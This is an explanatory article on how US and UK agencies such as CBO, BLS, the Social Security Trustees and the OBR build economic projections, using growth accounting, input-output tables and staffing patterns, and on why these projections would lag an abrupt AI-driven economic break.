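# How government economic projections would fail if AI caused an abrupt economic break

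## What official economic projections are and who relies on them

Official economic projections are year-by-year paths for output, employment, prices, tax receipts and public spending that a government agency works out from stated assumptions and publishes on a schedule. Governments use them to plan budgets, pensions, job training and health care. One of the most widely used comes from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that works for the US Congress. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), published in February, projects that the economy will grow by 2.2 percent in 2026, after inflation, and then by 1.8 percent a year until 2036. It projects that unemployment will average 4.6 percent in 2026 and then drift down to 4.2 percent. Federal debt is projected to climb from 101 percent of the country's yearly output to 120 percent, past the previous high of 106 percent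 in 1946 (CBO 2026).

Congress usually starts from CBO's central projection when it writes its annual budget resolution, which sets overall totals for spending and revenue, according to the Concord Coalition's *Understanding the CBO Baseline*. Congress also measures new bills against that projection. CBO estimates that the big tax and spending law of 2025 added $4.7 trillion to ten years of deficits, compared with the projection it had made a year earlier. A central projection used for comparison in this way is called a baseline.

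The baseline projects smooth growth, as do most of its counterparts elsewhere. These forecasts do take AI into account. CBO expects productivity to grow faster as firms adopt generative AI, but it also expects slow growth in the workforce to hold back economic growth. The data don't yet contradict the baseline. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, found only small effects on productivity and jobs so far. The projections would fail if AI pushed the economy off such a path within a few years, faster than the agencies revise them.

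### Who produces them

Congress set up CBO in 1974, and the founding law requires it to report each year on spending, revenue and deficits. CBO projects ten years ahead and, once a year, extends the budget projections to thirty. It normally publishes a full outlook each winter and an update in August, although the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *February 2026 CBO Baseline Webinar* (2026) lists only one baseline for 2025. Lawmakers use CBO's baseline to determine whether a bill is subject to various budget enforcement procedures. CBO's cost estimates for bills are advisory, and the House and Senate Budget Committees are responsible for enforcement, according to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office*.

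The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the US government's main source of employment data, projects jobs by industry and occupation ten years ahead and updates its projections every year. The latest edition, BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026), projects that total employment will grow 3.5 percent, from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, compared with 10.9 percent in the previous decade. It projects that office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs, while computer and mathematical occupations will grow by 7.3 percent. Students and career counsellors read these figures, but government uses them more heavily. State workforce agencies build their own projections from them, and policymakers use both sets to decide which training to fund.

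The Trustees of the US Social Security and Medicare programmes project much further ahead, over 75 years. The law requires them to report to Congress every year, and actuaries in the two programmes do the calculations. The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) explains that 75 years is long enough to cover the remaining lifetime of virtually everyone now in the system. (OASDI is the official abbreviation for Social Security's retirement, survivors and disability insurance.) The result that makes the news is the date when reserves run out, which gives Congress a deadline that changes with the assumptions. The Social Security and Medicare Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026) projects that the fund that pays retirement and survivor benefits will use up its reserves in the last quarter of 2032, after which its income will cover 78 percent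 of the benefits the law promises.

In the United Kingdom the link between projection and policy is tighter. The government created the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in 2010 as an independent forecaster, and by law it must produce at least two five-year forecasts each financial year. The government has adopted these as its official forecasts for the Budget. Ministers may disagree with them, but HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026) obliges them to explain why to Parliament. The charter also contains the fiscal mandate, which requires the current budget (day-to-day spending against revenue) to be in surplus by 2029-30, and the OBR decides whether the government is on course to meet it. OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, shows the government meeting the mandate by £15 billion. That margin is roughly 1 percent of either receipts or spending,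 each of which exceeds £1.5 trillion by the end of the forecast. Only one of the year's two forecasts need be used to assess the mandate. The Chancellor told Parliament in January that the spring forecast would not assess it (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Each spring and autumn, the European Commission publishes full forecasts of growth, prices, employment and public finances for every EU member state, covering the next year or two. About every three years it also publishes projections of pension and health costs over several decades. Under the fiscal rules the EU adopted in 2024, the Commission uses its own projections of growth and debt to propose a spending path to governments whose deficit or debt is above the EU's limits.

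### Projection and prediction

CBO writes that its baseline projections "are not predictions of budgetary or economic outcomes". The BLS handbook similarly distinguishes forecasts, which try to get the actual figure right, usually in the near term, from projections, which trace long-run trends under a set of assumptions. A projection in effect describes roughly how the economy will look if current laws stay in force and nothing dramatic happens.

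Official projections can miss because the conditions they assume do not hold. Suppose Congress passes a tax cut that expires in 2028, and everyone expects it to extend the cut. CBO must generally project revenue as though the cut will lapse. If Congress then extends it, receipts will fall short of the projection even though CBO made no mistake. An older CBO brief, *What Is a Current-Law Economic Baseline?*, warns for this reason that comparisons with private forecasters can mislead. The OBR calls its product a forecast but works under similar constraints. The law bars it from considering alternative policies, and its central forecast is conditional on the government's stated policy and on the absence of shocks.

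In early 2026, conflict in the Middle East drove up energy prices a few days before the OBR published its March forecast, too late for the forecasters to include it. By October they had raised their inflation forecast for 2027 from 2 percent to 3½ percent. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) distinguishes a "difference", which is any gap between forecast and outcome, from an "error", which is something the forecasters would have corrected beforehand had they spotted it. It attributes most differences to new policy or events.

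The assumptions behind BLS projections include no major new wars, no pandemics, an economy at about full employment in the final year, and an overall pace of technological change "consistent with past experience". A sudden acceleration caused by AI would break the last of these assumptions, just as a major war would break the first. BLS says that if technology advanced much faster than it has historically, its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results".

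This assumption about technology differs from the one about current law, which Congress has told CBO to make. BLS says it chose its assumption because it has no data on how AI would affect productivity in one industry compared with another, and it regards guesses as too speculative. That is a respectable reason, but it rests on a judgement about evidence, which can prove wrong in a way that a legal instruction can't. CBO's economic forecast is even more exposed to error. The agency aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, so once it has assumed current law, its growth forecast is close to an ordinary prediction.

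The distinction does little to protect the people who use the numbers. A finance minister who has spent up to a £15 billion margin is short of money if growth is lower than projected, whether the OBR calls the gap a difference or an error.

### The vocabulary of growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and real GDP is that value adjusted for price changes. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The Social Security actuaries use this measure, while CBO often uses output per worker, which also changes when people work longer or shorter weeks.

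Output can rise because people work more hours, because they have more capital to work with (machines, buildings, software), or because the economy gets more out of the same hours and the same capital. Economists call the last part total factor productivity (TFP). They can't observe it directly, so they calculate it as whatever growth remains after they have counted labour and capital. The standard bookkeeping, known as growth accounting, fits on one line:

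output growth = TFP growth + (capital share × capital growth) + (labour share × labour growth)

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the rest. The Social Security Trustees put the ratio of labour compensation to GDP at 0.580 in 2025, counting the income of unincorporated business owners as labour income. They assume that it will recover to 0.612 by 2035.

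This example uses round, illustrative numbers, not any agency's own. The labour share is 0.6 and the capital share 0.4. Capital grows by 2 percent a year, hours worked by 0.3 percent, and TFP by 0.8 percent. Output then grows by about 1.8 percent a year, the same as CBO's long-run figure, with 0.8 points from TFP, 0.8 from capital and 0.18 from hours. Labour productivity growth is output growth minus hours growth, or about 1.5 percent. If AI raises TFP growth to 2.8 percent and nothing else changes, output grows by 3.8 percent a year and after five years is about 10 percent above the old path.

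Potential output is what an economy could produce with its labour and capital in use at normal, sustainable rates. It sets the long-run path in all these projections. Actual output can run above or below potential for a while, and the output gap is the difference between them as a percentage of potential. An economy that could produce 100 and produces 98 has a gap of minus 2 percent. The Social Security Trustees put the US economy 0.8 percent above its sustainable level in the third quarter of 2025 and expect the excess to fade by early 2029. In most official projections, output returns to potential within the horizon and unemployment settles at a normal rate. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) puts unemployment at that rate, 4.2 percent, in 2032.

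A structural break is a lasting change in the average growth rates, or in the relationships between economic quantities, that a forecaster estimated from past data. For example, US productivity growth fell from 2.64 percent a year between 1969 and 1973 to 1.06 percent between 1973 and 1979, according to the Trustees' figures. A forecaster in 1973 who assumed the earlier rate would continue would have projected growth more than twice as fast as the actual rate through 1979.

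### When a break becomes a discontinuity

An AI discontinuity is a structural break, caused by AI, that changes the economy so much within a few years that yearly revisions to projections can't keep up. Speed determines whether AI's effect counts as a discontinuity. If AI adds 10 percent to output over 25 years, annual growth rises by about 0.4 percentage points. The OBR already tests a change of about that size. It calculates that borrowing could be £50 billion lower if productivity growth is half a percentage point above forecast, and £40 billion higher if it is half a point below. If the same 10 percent arrives in five years, annual growth rises by about 2 points, about four times the change the OBR tests.

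Annual revision can correct projections for slow change, but it works less well for an abrupt break, partly because data reach forecasters late. CBO's February 2026 projections reflected economic developments only up to 3 December 2025, about two months before publication. The Trustees set their 2026 assumptions in February, using data that generally ran to the third quarter of 2025. A single strong year also looks much like an ordinary upswing, so a sensible forecaster will raise the level of output and leave the long-run growth rate mostly alone. In the example above, with true growth at 3.8 percent and a projected trend of 1.8, an agency that corrected the level perfectly every year but kept its trend would still project output five years ahead about 10 percent too low each time.

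The published margins of uncertainty don't fully cover this case either. CBO gives a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 will fall between 0.5 and 3.9 percent. The OBR bases the bands around its growth and inflation forecasts on its past errors and states that it assumes future errors will resemble them, so the bands reflect only the size of the errors it has already made.

### Three ways to be wrong

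The simplest way a projection can fail is for total output, debt or employment to end up far from the projected level. Agencies test for this, though mostly with modest departures from their projections. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) works through four worse economic scenarios, each of which adds between $166 billion and $379 billion to a projected ten-year deficit of $24.4 trillion. By comparison, if the economy were 10 percent larger than projected and the government collected the 17.7 percent of GDP that CBO projects for 2027, it would take in about $590 billion more in one year.

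That sum assumes the extra income is taxable in the usual proportions, and it might not be. A projection can be right about total jobs or income but wrong about how they are distributed. In CBO's figures, wages and salaries stay near 42 percent of GDP through 2036. If GDP matched the projection but 4 percentage points of it moved from wages to profits, and taxable wages shrank in proportion, payroll taxes would fall by nearly a tenth, or about $250 billion in 2036. Corporate income tax receipts would rise, but that money goes to the general budget, while payroll taxes supply about 91 percent of the income of Social Security's retirement fund. BLS points out that if AI raised productivity equally in every industry, output would be higher but its employment projections would not change. Only uneven gains would move jobs between industries and occupations, which is what matters to a student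 choosing a course, and BLS has no data on those gains.

A projection's errors are harder to notice when the total turns out right. This happened with a scenario the OBR drew up in July 2020, early in the pandemic. Its forecasters did not anticipate the inflation that followed, and could not have foreseen the energy shock of 2022. By 2024-25, tax receipts and public spending were both far from the scenario's figures, but in the same direction, so borrowing came out broadly where the scenario had put it.

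AI could produce the same sort of coincidence on a larger scale. If TFP growth in the earlier growth-accounting line doubled to 1.6 percent and hours worked fell by 1 percent a year instead of rising by 0.3 percent, output would still grow by 1.8 percent a year. After ten years, hours worked would be a tenth lower instead of the projected 3 percent higher, but anyone who checked only GDP would find the projection on track.

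## How input-output tables and staffing tables carry today's economy forward

BLS projects the number of jobs in each occupation from the top down. It estimates how many people will be in the workforce and how much they will produce, divides that output among industries, and then divides each industry's jobs among occupations. The first division uses an input-output table, which lists what each industry buys from every other industry to make its output. The second uses a staffing pattern, which gives each occupation's share of an industry's jobs, such as paralegals' share of law-firm jobs. Both tables describe how firms worked some years ago, and they could become outdated if AI leads firms to buy different things and employ different people.

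### From population to final demand

BLS sets out its projection method in six steps in its Handbook of Methods, and it has kept the basic approach since the late 1970s. The first step is to project the labour force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one. BLS takes the Census Bureau's population projections and multiplies each age, sex, race and ethnic group by the share of the group it expects to be in the labour force. Analysts get those shares by extending past trends. They first convert each share into the logarithm of its odds (a share of 80 percent has odds of 4 to 1), which keeps the projected share between zero and 100 percent however far they extend the trend.

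BLS next projects GDP with a model of the US economy licensed from S&P Global. It supplies the model with the labour force projection and with growth rates for output, productivity and prices that it chooses outside the model. The model always reaches full employment in the target year, so the total number of jobs depends mainly on the size of the labour force.

BLS then breaks GDP down into final demand, which is what consumers, investors, governments and foreign customers buy, excluding what firms buy from each other to use up in production. For consumer spending, it uses equations that relate purchases of each type of product to income, prices and past habits. It also separates the value of a product from what shops and transport companies add, so that it doesn't count shop workers' jobs as textile mill jobs. If someone pays $20 for a sweater that the shop marked up by $10, BLS credits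 $10 to textiles and $10 to retail trade.

### The Leontief calculation

Industries sell to one another as well as to final buyers, so final demand alone doesn't show how much each industry must produce. A law firm that sells advice to a client, for example, buys software from a company that rents servers. Wassily Leontief found a way to add up all the purchases along such chains, which won him the 1973 Nobel prize in economics.

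Let x be the list of industries' outputs and d the list of final demands. Let A be a table of technical coefficients, each of which is the value of one industry's product that another industry needs to make a dollar of output. Every industry must produce enough to supply both the other industries and the final buyers:

x = Ax + d

Solving for x gives the Leontief equation:

x = (I − A)⁻¹ d

Here I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1, and the exponent −1 marks a matrix inverse, which works like division.

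Take an invented economy with two industries, office services (bookkeeping, typing, customer support) and computing. Final buyers want $100 million of each. To make a dollar of output, each industry needs 20 cents of its own product and 10 cents of the other's:

A = [0.2 0.1; 0.1 0.2]

The rows are the products and the columns are the industries that buy them, with office services first. To make $100 million of each product for final buyers, firms need $30 million of each as inputs. To make those inputs they need another $9 million of each, then $2.7 million, and so on. Total output comes to $142.9 million in each industry. If office services employ 8 people per $1 million of output and computing employs 2, the economy has 1,429 jobs.

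Now suppose both industries halve what they spend on office services and buy computing instead. The table becomes:

A = [0.1 0.05; 0.2 0.25]

To meet the same final demand, firms now produce $120.3 million of office services and $165.4 million of computing, and they employ 1,293 people. If office-services firms also use AI in their own work and need only 4 people per $1 million of output, employment falls to 812.

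| Case | Office services output ($m) | Computing output ($m) | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old inputs, old staffing | 142.9 | 142.9 | 1,429 |
| New inputs, old staffing | 120.3 | 165.4 | 1,293 |
| Old inputs, half the office staff per $1m | 142.9 | 142.9 | 857 |
| New inputs, half the office staff per $1m | 120.3 | 165.4 | 812 |

A forecaster who kept the old figures throughout would overstate employment by about 10 percent if only the inputs changed, and by 76 percent if the number of workers per $1 million of output also changed. In this example, most of the error comes from the out-of-date estimate of how much labour each industry needs, rather than from the out-of-date input-output table.

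The example leaves out a lot by keeping final demand fixed at $100 million for each product. If office services took half as much labour, they would probably get cheaper, and customers might buy more of them. In the last case, final demand for office services would have to rise from $100 million to about $221 million, valued at the old prices, to bring employment back to 1,429. Computing firms would also build data centres, which would add to final demand. But the 617 people who had lost their jobs would have less to spend. The Leontief equation contains no prices, wages or dates, so it can't be used to work out which effect is larger or how long the adjustment takes. BLS's procedure is better here because its consumer spending equations include income and prices. But it fixes total employment beforehand, so jobs that disappear from one industry have to reappear in another.

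The formula BLS actually uses, which comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles US GDP, is a little longer:

g = D(I − BD)⁻¹e

In this version, g is industry output, e is final demand by product, and B gives the amount of each product that each industry uses per dollar of output. D gives the share of each product that each industry makes. BLS needs D because some industries make more than one product. If every industry made only its own product, D would equal I and the formula would reduce to Leontief's. BLS uses the same data to publish tables of the jobs that $1 million of an industry's main product generates across all industries. In the original two-industry example, $1 million of final demand for office services supports about 10.5 jobs, 8 directly and 2.5 through the purchases that follow.

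### How old the tables are

BEA prepares its detailed "benchmark" tables about every five years, mainly from the Economic Census, a survey of US businesses, according to *Benchmark I-O Accounts*, a help page from IMPLAN, a company that sells input-output data. The latest benchmark describes 2017, and BEA released it in September 2023. The 2026 update, which BEA described in its *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), was an annual revision covering 2021 onwards. BLS's projections for 2035 therefore rely on a most detailed record of who buys what from whom that describes the economy 18 years earlier, five years before ChatGPT's release.

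BLS updates the 2017 table using BEA's annual tables, which are much less detailed. It uses the benchmark proportions to split the annual tables into finer industries, then balances each table with a procedure called RAS, which repeatedly scales the rows and columns until they match known totals. In 2023, BLS's *input output matrix* (2023) page offered a table for each year from 1997 to 2022 and a projected one for 2032. BLS first estimates the future table from historical relationships and projected final demand. Analysts then revise it to allow for changing trends in what industries buy, as BLS's *Employment Projections Methods Overview* explains.

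This method keeps old proportions in the places where AI might change them most. Suppose annual data show that a group of ten service industries doubled its computing purchases, but the data don't show that one industry did nearly all the extra buying. If BLS splits the total by the benchmark proportions, it will spread the increase across all ten industries, unless an analyst knows where the increase occurred and adjusts the split.

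If BEA takes as long to publish future benchmarks as it took to publish the last one, the detailed table for 2022 will appear around 2028, and the table for 2027, the first to describe an economy in which firms had used generative AI for several years, will appear around 2033.

### From industry output to occupations

Once BLS has each industry's output, it estimates the hours of work needed to produce that output. For each industry it fits an equation to past data, in which hours depend on output, on wages relative to the price of the industry's product, and on a time trend that represents technological change. The figure of 8 jobs per $1 million in the example would come from this step. Analysts compare the resulting productivity growth with the industry's history and can change it if they expect the industry to depart from past behaviour. The industry figures also have to agree with total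 employment from the economy-wide model.

Staffing patterns then divide each industry's jobs among occupations. They come from a survey of employers, which BLS ran on a three-year cycle when it published the 2006–16 edition of its *Occupational Outlook Handbook*. To project a pattern, BLS economists read articles, interview experts, and look at historical data and other organisations' projections, then raise or lower an occupation's share of the industry's jobs. They sort the reasons into five kinds: changes in what the industry produces, who employs the workers, how productive an occupation is, which occupation does a task, and whether a person or a machine does it. AI could plausibly cause any of the last three.

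An industry's staffing shares must add up to 100 percent, so lowering one occupation's share raises the others. For example, a legal industry might have 1,000 projected jobs, with 500 lawyers, 200 paralegals and 300 others. If an economist decides that AI will reduce the need for paralegals by a quarter, to 150, the shares account for only 950 jobs. The economist then scales every occupation up to bring the total back to 1,000, which gives 526 lawyers, 158 paralegals and 316 others. The number of lawyers has risen, although nobody argued for an increase. BLS reviews the scaled shares to catch unintended changes like this one. But a staffing pattern can only move jobs around within an industry. To project a smaller legal industry, analysts would have to change its output or its productivity.

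### How BLS allows for AI

BLS assumes that technology will keep to its historical pace, then adjusts individual occupations. Its fact sheet *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, updated in August 2026, describes these adjustments as conservative, made where there is "convincing evidence for a change". The research behind them covers language models, image and video generation, and agentic AI. Most of the changes are in computer and mathematical jobs, arts and media, several business and office groups, and legal services. The changes also include older adjustments that BLS kept or removed.

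BLS can't research every occupation equally. *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*, a poster its projections team presented, reports that staff chose which occupations to study by using published scores of how much of each occupation's work AI could do.

*Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) explains what counts as good evidence, starting with two older cases. In the early 2000s, BLS could see digital cameras replacing film, so it overrode its models and projected that photo-processing jobs would fall by 23.6 percent between 2004 and 2014. In the 2010s, it made no adjustment for self-driving trucks because it thought regulation and safety concerns would hold them back. The number of heavy truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023.

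The truck decision looks good. The camera decision was right about direction, but photo-processing jobs fell from 86,300 to 28,800, or by about two-thirds, nearly three times the projected decline. BLS missed most of the change even though the technology was mature, the path to adoption was clear and the agency had decided to act.

The AI case studies use information available in June 2024 and projections for 2023–33. BLS projected that employment of software developers would grow by 17.9 percent, because AI might make software cheaper and so raise demand for it. It projected growth of 5.2 percent for lawyers and 1.2 percent for paralegals, reasoning that lawyers must check AI's output for errors and that clients may want a person to advise them. It projected declines of 4.4 percent for claims adjusters, because AI can estimate payouts from drone photographs, and 3.9 percent for credit analysts.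 Employment of personal financial advisers would grow by 17.1 percent despite competition from automated services, because the population is ageing and older clients rarely use them.

Each of these arguments is reasonable, but several depend on weaknesses that AI had in 2024. Machovec and colleagues write that AI is expected mainly to affect occupations whose core tasks it can most easily replicate "in its current form". A projection to 2033 based on the AI of 2024 will be accurate for lawyers only if AI keeps making enough errors to keep them busy checking its work, or if courts and clients insist on human review anyway.

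### What the 2026 edition projects

In the 2025–35 edition, published in August 2026, BLS cites AI as a source of demand about as often as a source of job losses. It expects data centres and other AI infrastructure to raise demand for electricity, which accounts for much of the 9.8 percent job growth it projects in utilities. It projects that employment in computing infrastructure and data processing will grow 25.1 percent, and that professional, scientific and technical services will gain 926,700 jobs, partly from AI research and consulting. The projected losses are in office support, sales and production, where AI adds to a decline that older technology had already started.

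The changes between editions are more informative than any single edition. *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (Rieley and Colato 2026) gives the figures below for the middle edition. The earlier figures come from Machovec and colleagues, and the latest come from BLS's August release and its handbook page *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*.

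| Projected ten-year job growth (percent) | 2023–33 | 2024–34 | 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Computer occupations | 11.7 | 8.6 | 6 |
| Software developers | 17.9 | 15.8 | 10 |
| Business and financial occupations | 6.9 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Legal occupations | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

Between the last two editions, BLS raised its projection for total employment growth but cut projected growth for the wider computer and mathematical group from 10.1 percent to 7.3 percent. For software developers, the first edition projected 1,995,700 jobs in 2033, while the third projects 1,892,600 in 2035, about 100,000 fewer despite the later date. Over those two revisions, the number of developer jobs BLS expects to be added in a decade fell by more than 40 percent.

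BLS's August release attributes the remaining growth mainly to the spread of digital tools and AI systems, but does not explain the cut. Annual revision is clearly having some effect. Projections would drift down like this if AI were moderately slowing the growth of developer jobs, or if the market for developers were changing quickly and BLS were following a year or two behind. Three editions are too few to tell the two apart.

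### The AI exposure categories

Alongside the 2026 projections, BLS released a new table that sorts all 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure to AI. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* describes how staff combined five outside sources. Three are theoretical. One of these, by Felten, Raj and Seamans, uses survey answers on whether AI applications relate to the abilities a job requires. The other two, by Eloundou and colleagues and by Eisfeldt and colleagues, estimate whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. The remaining two sources use records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, and match those uses to work tasks.

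The five sources use different scales, so BLS converts each score to a percentile rank, the proportion of occupations that score lower. It then takes the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two observed ranks. An occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and observed ranks of 0.7 and 0.5 would have medians of 0.8 and 0.6. An algorithm uses these two medians to sort the occupations into four clusters. When a source lacks an occupation, BLS predicts the missing rank, which it did for 211 of the 4,155 combinations of occupation and source.

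BLS says that an occupation's AI exposure category is not a forecast of employment, wages, productivity or adoption. The News International's *High-paying jobs booming despite heavy AI exposure* (2026) counted 206 occupations in the "very high" group, more than 100 of which pay at least $75,000 and are expected to grow. Software developers are among them, while physician assistants and optometrists rank low.

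The categories have two limits that matter if AI advances quickly. The theoretical sources reflect what AI could do no later than mid-2023, before most of the systems that firms use today were released. The ranks are also relative, so they don't measure the overall level of exposure. If AI became able to do twice as much of the work in every occupation, every rank and category would stay the same. A student can use the table to compare accounting with nursing, but not to learn whether both are more exposed than they were a year ago.

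### How fast the tables usually change

BLS defends its approach by appealing to history. Machovec and colleagues argue that new technology displaces workers more slowly than technologists expect, because firms need time to learn to use it and because it often changes the tasks within a job without eliminating the job. They point out that smartphones changed many workplaces but probably put few people out of work. If input and staffing patterns usually change gradually, it is sensible to extend past trends, and an analyst who predicts a sudden change will usually be wrong.

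Anne Carter's *Structural Change in the American Economy* (1970), the best-known early study of the question, partly supports this defence. It compared US input-output tables from 1939, 1947 and 1958 by calculating what each year's technology would have required to deliver the same final demand. Firms changed which materials they bought, but the total amount they bought from one another changed little. The labour they needed fell much more. These results support BLS on technical coefficients, but falling labour needs cause most of the error in the two-industry example. BLS does allow for them through the time trend in its hours equations, but that trend reflects the average pace of the past.

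Leontief tried instead to write the new technology into the tables in advance. In *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986), he and Faye Duchin changed the coefficients industry by industry to reflect how computers and robots might spread. They calculated that with rapid adoption, the US would need about 20 million (nearly 12 percent) fewer workers in 2000 than it would need to produce the same goods with 1980 technology. Clerical workers would fall from about 18 percent of employment in 1978 to about 11 percent in 2000.

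No such gap in employment appeared, and the unemployment rate in 2000 was about 4 percent. Leontief and Duchin had not forecast mass unemployment, since they held final demand fixed, as the example above does. In practice, the economy used the labour it saved to produce other things. Their clerical projection is a fairer test. According to Rieley and Colato, office and administrative support accounted for 19.3 million of the 170 million US jobs in 2024, which is 11.4 percent. The US seems to have reached the clerical share that Leontief and Duchin projected for 2000 about a quarter of a century late, though the comparison is rough because definitions have changed since the 1980s.

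That is good evidence for BLS's caution. Two economists who understood the method very well got the direction of change right and the date badly wrong, and a student who had followed them would have avoided office work decades too early. It is weaker evidence about AI, because firms adopting computers in the 1980s had to buy machines and train staff to use them, whereas AI software runs on equipment that most offices already own. Firms adopting AI still have to go through the slower parts of the process, such as reorganising work and satisfying regulators.

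If an industry halves its labour per dollar of output over 20 years, that ratio falls by about 3.4 percent a year, and BLS's trend can capture most of the decline as new data arrive. If the halving takes five years, the ratio falls by about 13 percent a year. If BEA took as long as it did to produce its 2017 benchmark, the change would be complete before BEA published a detailed table for the year the change began.

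## How agencies project productivity growth

BLS picks a rate of productivity growth and feeds it into an outside company's model. CBO and the OBR derive their rates from past averages, then adjust for changes that past data don't reflect, such as a new law or the spread of AI. The OBR's *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (2025) calls trend productivity growth "one of the most important and uncertain forecast judgements". It matters so much because errors compound, so an error of half a percentage point a year grows to about 5 percent of output in a decade.

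### CBO's growth equation

CBO first projects potential output, then uses a separate model of the whole economy to project how actual output moves around it. According to *CBO's Economic Forecast* (Betz 2025), potential output depends mainly on the potential labour force, the services that firms get from their capital, and potential TFP in the nonfarm business sector (roughly, private firms outside farming). That sector produces about 75 percent of potential output (CBO 2021).

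In a working paper on the 2025 tax and spending law, CBO (2026) defines potential TFP to exclude cyclical changes, because otherwise a recession that left factories idle would look like a loss of technology.

The equation for nonfarm business is a version of the growth-accounting line:

potential output growth = TFP growth + 0.7 × growth in hours + 0.3 × growth in capital services

CBO weighted labor at 0.7 and capital at 0.3, according to *CBO Forecasts*, a critical blog post from about 2016. It assumed these weights because workers received about 70 percent of the sector's income and owners of capital about 30 percent. Economists call this form, with weights that never change, a Cobb-Douglas production function. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, also uses one, as *The OECD potential output estimation methodology* explains.

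The blog post argues that the equation adds very little. Because TFP is a remainder, mistakes elsewhere tend to cancel out. If CBO overstates the growth of capital services by 1 percentage point a year, and capital has a weight of 0.3, its estimate of past TFP growth will be 0.3 points too low. If CBO carries both mistakes into the future, projected output will be the same as if it had extended the trend in output per worker. The post finds two exceptions. CBO takes its labour force from population projections, and it expects federal borrowing to crowd out some private investment.

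The arithmetic is right, although CBO has since changed how it estimates the trend. The second exception matters more to CBO than to the critic. Shackleton (2018), in *Estimating and Projecting Potential Output Using CBO's Forecasting Growth Model*, explains that the model keeps the agency's projections of work and investment consistent with its projections of taxes and spending. CBO spends much of its time estimating the effects of budget bills, so it needs that consistency even if the equation forecasts growth no better than a straight line extended from past data.

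### Which years count, and what CBO adds

CBO used to measure most trends from the start of the last full business cycle, so in 2016 it used the years since 2001. By July 2025, according to Betz, it based long-run TFP growth on a weighted average of the past 25 years. That period includes the financial crisis, the weak decade that followed, and the pandemic, as well as the spread of broadband, smartphones and cloud computing.

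CBO then adds the effects of policies or economic changes that differ significantly from those of the past 25 years. Betz gives several examples. CBO estimates that an extra dollar of public infrastructure raises potential GDP by 12.4 cents, so an extra $500 billion in federal infrastructure spending, paid for by cutting other spending, would raise GDP by 0.12 percent in 2034. CBO also adjusts for the immigration surge of the early 2020s, which slowly raises innovation over ten years by adding scientists and engineers but lowers TFP over the first five by making the workforce younger and less educated.

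In the House-passed version of the 2025 tax and spending bill, CBO expected more oil and gas leasing, research incentives and wireless spectrum auctions to raise TFP, and cuts in skilled immigration and student aid to lower it. CBO bases such adjustments on research into each policy, and most are very small.

Judgement has a larger effect when CBO decides how much of a recent change will last. Shackleton wrote in an earlier article, *Why Is CBO's Projection of GDP Growth Slower Than Past Rates of Growth?*, that the agency expected some of the previous decade's unusually slow TFP growth to persist for part of the next. No equation determines how much of the slow growth would last or for how long.

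### The 0.1-point assumption for AI

CBO's first report on AI, in December 2024, described the channels through which AI could affect the economy and the budget but gave no growth estimate (CBO 2024). CBO said the direction, size and timing of the budget effects were uncertain. The House Budget Committee, which had commissioned the report, called it a qualitative analysis and highlighted its comparison of AI with the steam engine and electrification.

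The Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) February 2026 outlook assumes that greater investment in AI and wider use of it will raise total factor productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade, according to Gaudette and Moller (2026), in *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*. As a result, projected output in 2036 is about 1 percent higher than it would be without AI, according to Bove (2026), in *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*, which matches ten years of compounding at 0.1 points. CBO lists AI's contribution to growth among the outlook's key uncertainties. It describes its growth projections after 2026 as generally the same as a year earlier, partly because slow labour force growth offsets the boost from AI.

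The 0.1 points added for AI seem small for a technology that CBO had compared with electricity, but they come on top of a 25-year average that already includes the gains from the technologies of the 2000s and 2010s. A forecaster who extends that average assumes that something will keep delivering gains of that size. AI could therefore be the main source of productivity growth in the 2030s and still add nothing to the projection if it only replaced gains that older technologies had stopped providing. On this reading, the 0.1 points are how much more AI is expected to add to growth than earlier technologies did.

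Others would choose a bigger number. Gaudette and Moller, of the think tank Third Way, applied estimates from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, and estimated a 1.9 percent gain in GDP by 2035. Douglas Elmendorf, who ran CBO from 2009 to 2015, told The Center Square, a news service, that he doesn't think "anybody can know", but that he would add a bigger boost than 0.1 points to the 1.1 percent average productivity growth that CBO projects over three decades.

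CBO's estimate is also small partly because the agency aims for the middle of the likely outcomes. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that AI adds 0.1 points a year and a 20 percent chance that it adds 1.5. The median is 0.1 points, while the average is nearly 0.4. A forecaster who believed this could honestly publish 0.1 as the middle estimate, but budget planners who saw only that figure would not learn of the 20 percent chance of much faster growth.

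### What the cut-off left out

CBO's forecast used economic data available as of early December 2025, trade policy as of 20 November, and population projections that reflected policy at the end of September. It therefore excludes the conflict with Iran that began early in 2026. In May, CBO told senators in *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) that it had not finished analyzing the conflict's likely economic effects. It also cited newer evidence on tariffs. CBO had assumed that foreign exporters absorb about 5 percent of the cost, but some later research put the share at 10 to 15 percent by late 2025.

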